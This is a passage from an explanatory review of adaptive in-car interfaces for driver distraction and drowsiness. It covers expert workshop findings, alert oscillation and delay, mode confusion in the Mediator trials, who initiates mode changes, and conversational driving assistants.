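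The experts treated distraction as mostly voluntary and quick to correct. They wanted alerts that tell drivers they are distracted and direct their eyes to the road. Some proposed locking the touchscreen or sending the alert to the driver's phone. The experts regarded drowsiness as involuntary, and an alert does little to cure it, so they focused on getting the driver to stop. The car could suggest a café ahead, call a taxi or help a passenger take over. If the driver would not or could not stop, the car could give clearer directions or highlight the lane.

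The experts also identified risks. Extra support might encourage people to keep driving when they should stop. Taking away entertainment as a punishment might bore drowsy drivers and make them drowsier. Scoring people on their driving could tempt some to aim for the worst score. The experts wanted the strength of the response to match the accuracy of the detector, because a forced stop after a false alarm would destroy trust.

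McKerral and colleagues asked the groups to consider automation Levels 0 to 2 separately from Level 3 and above. At the lower levels, a car can mainly support the driver or make its assistance more sensitive, while at the higher levels it can also take control or bring itself to a safe stop. But not every group covered both ranges, and the discussions often mixed them, so the workshop did not produce a list of responses for each level.

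The results are informed opinion and do not show that any response works. The lead authors worked for Seeing Machines, which sells driver monitoring systems, and the workshop was largely based on the assumption that monitoring is valuable.

### Oscillation and delay

The instability that Hancock and Verwey feared could occur in a car that starts an alert when a driver's estimated sleepiness reaches 7 on the nine-point scale and stops it when the estimate falls below 7. The alert lowers the estimate to 6.5 and stops. A few minutes later, monotony raises the estimate back to 7 and the alert starts again. By the fifth alert, the driver is annoyed as well as sleepy.

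Engineers usually prevent rapid switching by setting different thresholds for starting and stopping a response, such as starting at 7 and stopping at 5, or by making each response last for a minimum time. Both methods make the car's behaviour steadier but slower to respond to real changes in the driver's state.

An adaptive interface is harder to understand when it responds late. In the Swedish car, the eye tracker detected distraction immediately, but the decision software delayed the warning by up to several seconds. The longest distractions typically lasted only a second or two beyond the allowance, so many drivers must have been looking at the road again when the warning came. Some also received warnings while checking their mirrors or blind spot.

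A weakness in the escalation thresholds also let a driver who had looked away for ten seconds cancel the stronger distraction warning with one glance at the road, much as brief glances restarted the timer in BlueCruise. The warning rose from level 1 to level 2 after more than 15 seconds if the driver had looked away for over 9 seconds in total. It dropped back to level 1 as soon as the driver looked at the road, provided the total was under 14 seconds.

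A car can also switch back and forth between driving modes. On one of the ten drives in the third trial, the car offered automation even for short stretches. Average comfort was highest on that drive, but opinions also varied the most. Some drivers evidently liked using automation whenever they could, while others may have found the extra switching a nuisance. Each return to manual driving also requires another handover, so a carmaker could reasonably withhold automation that will last only a minute or two.

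Over a longer period, drivers may learn to exploit the car's responses. The Mediator system recommended automated driving when it detected that a manual driver was distracted, and participants strongly agreed that such offers would make them use automation more. Switching to automation is safer than letting a distracted person steer, but if the car reliably offers it, drivers could pick up a phone just to get the offer, and they would be distracted at the wheel until the car took over. Neither the one-hour rides in Sweden nor the seven-person trial could measure this.

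### Confusion about who is driving

*Mode confusion* occurs when a driver misunderstands which mode the car is in or what that mode requires. A driver who thinks the car is in Driver Standby when it is in Continuous Mediation may look away from the road while still responsible for watching it. The danger grows with the number of modes, and an interface that selects modes for the driver adds chances to miss a change.

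In Sweden, the researchers asked people what they had to do and were allowed to do in each mode, such as watching the road, answering emails or sleeping. The Mediator interface did not improve their answers. With both interfaces, people were much less likely to answer correctly about Driver Standby and Time to Sleep than about manual driving. The countdown made them feel better informed about when their duties would next change, but this is of limited use to a driver who is unsure what the new duties will be.

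The design probably contributed. The interface used purple for both Driver Standby and Time to Sleep, and labelled both "piloted driving". Falling asleep is acceptable in Time to Sleep but dangerous in Driver Standby. Participants complained that the icons differed only in small details, such as a plus sign or a dashed hand. In the Italian trial, some people could not tell whether the word "degradata" (degraded) referred to them or to the car.

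A simpler set of modes might help more than a better display. Some Swedish participants liked having several levels of automation because each suits different roads, but ten worried that people would mix them up. A car could offer only manual driving and one automated mode per journey, though it would then use less of what the automation can do.

### Who makes the change

Adaptive interfaces are also easier to predict if the driver has a say in the changes. In the Mediator system, participants had to move a lever for most mode changes, so they at least knew that the mode had changed. However, the car switched between Driver Standby and Time to Sleep by itself. Entering Time to Sleep automatically does little harm, because it only gives the driver more freedom. Leaving it automatically is riskier, because a driver who sleeps through the change won't know that sleeping is no longer allowed.

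A sensible design would let the car add support without asking, for example by braking earlier, but require a deliberate response from the driver before giving them more responsibility. If the driver does not respond, the car should treat them as unavailable. Some of the Swedish participants asked for a similar step, in which they would confirm that they had seen a warning and knew they had to be more careful.

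Changes to the interface itself raise a similar choice. A driver can set a preferred volume or type of alert once and then know what to expect, but the car still has to choose when to give it. Carmakers could make the timing adaptive but keep the meaning and order of the signals fixed, so that a vibrating seat belt always means the same thing. The interface would be less personalised, but drivers could learn how it behaves.

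Recent proposals replace fixed decision rules with conversational agents. At McKerral's workshop, participants imagined a "digital guardian angel" that talks with drivers about their state and encourages them to stop. An agent such as Driver Assistant, the persuasive 2025 system described earlier, can explain why it is intervening, and the Swedish participants wanted more explanations of this kind. But drivers may find it hard to predict which strategy the agent will choose, since the same behaviour could bring a gentle hint one day and a stern warning the next.

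ELI, the 2026 assistant that discusses manoeuvres with the driver, limits this risk by leaving safety decisions to separate software. It treats silence as consent, which is harmless for a routine lane change that the automation carries out. But an agent that also managed handovers would need a clear answer before returning control to the driver.
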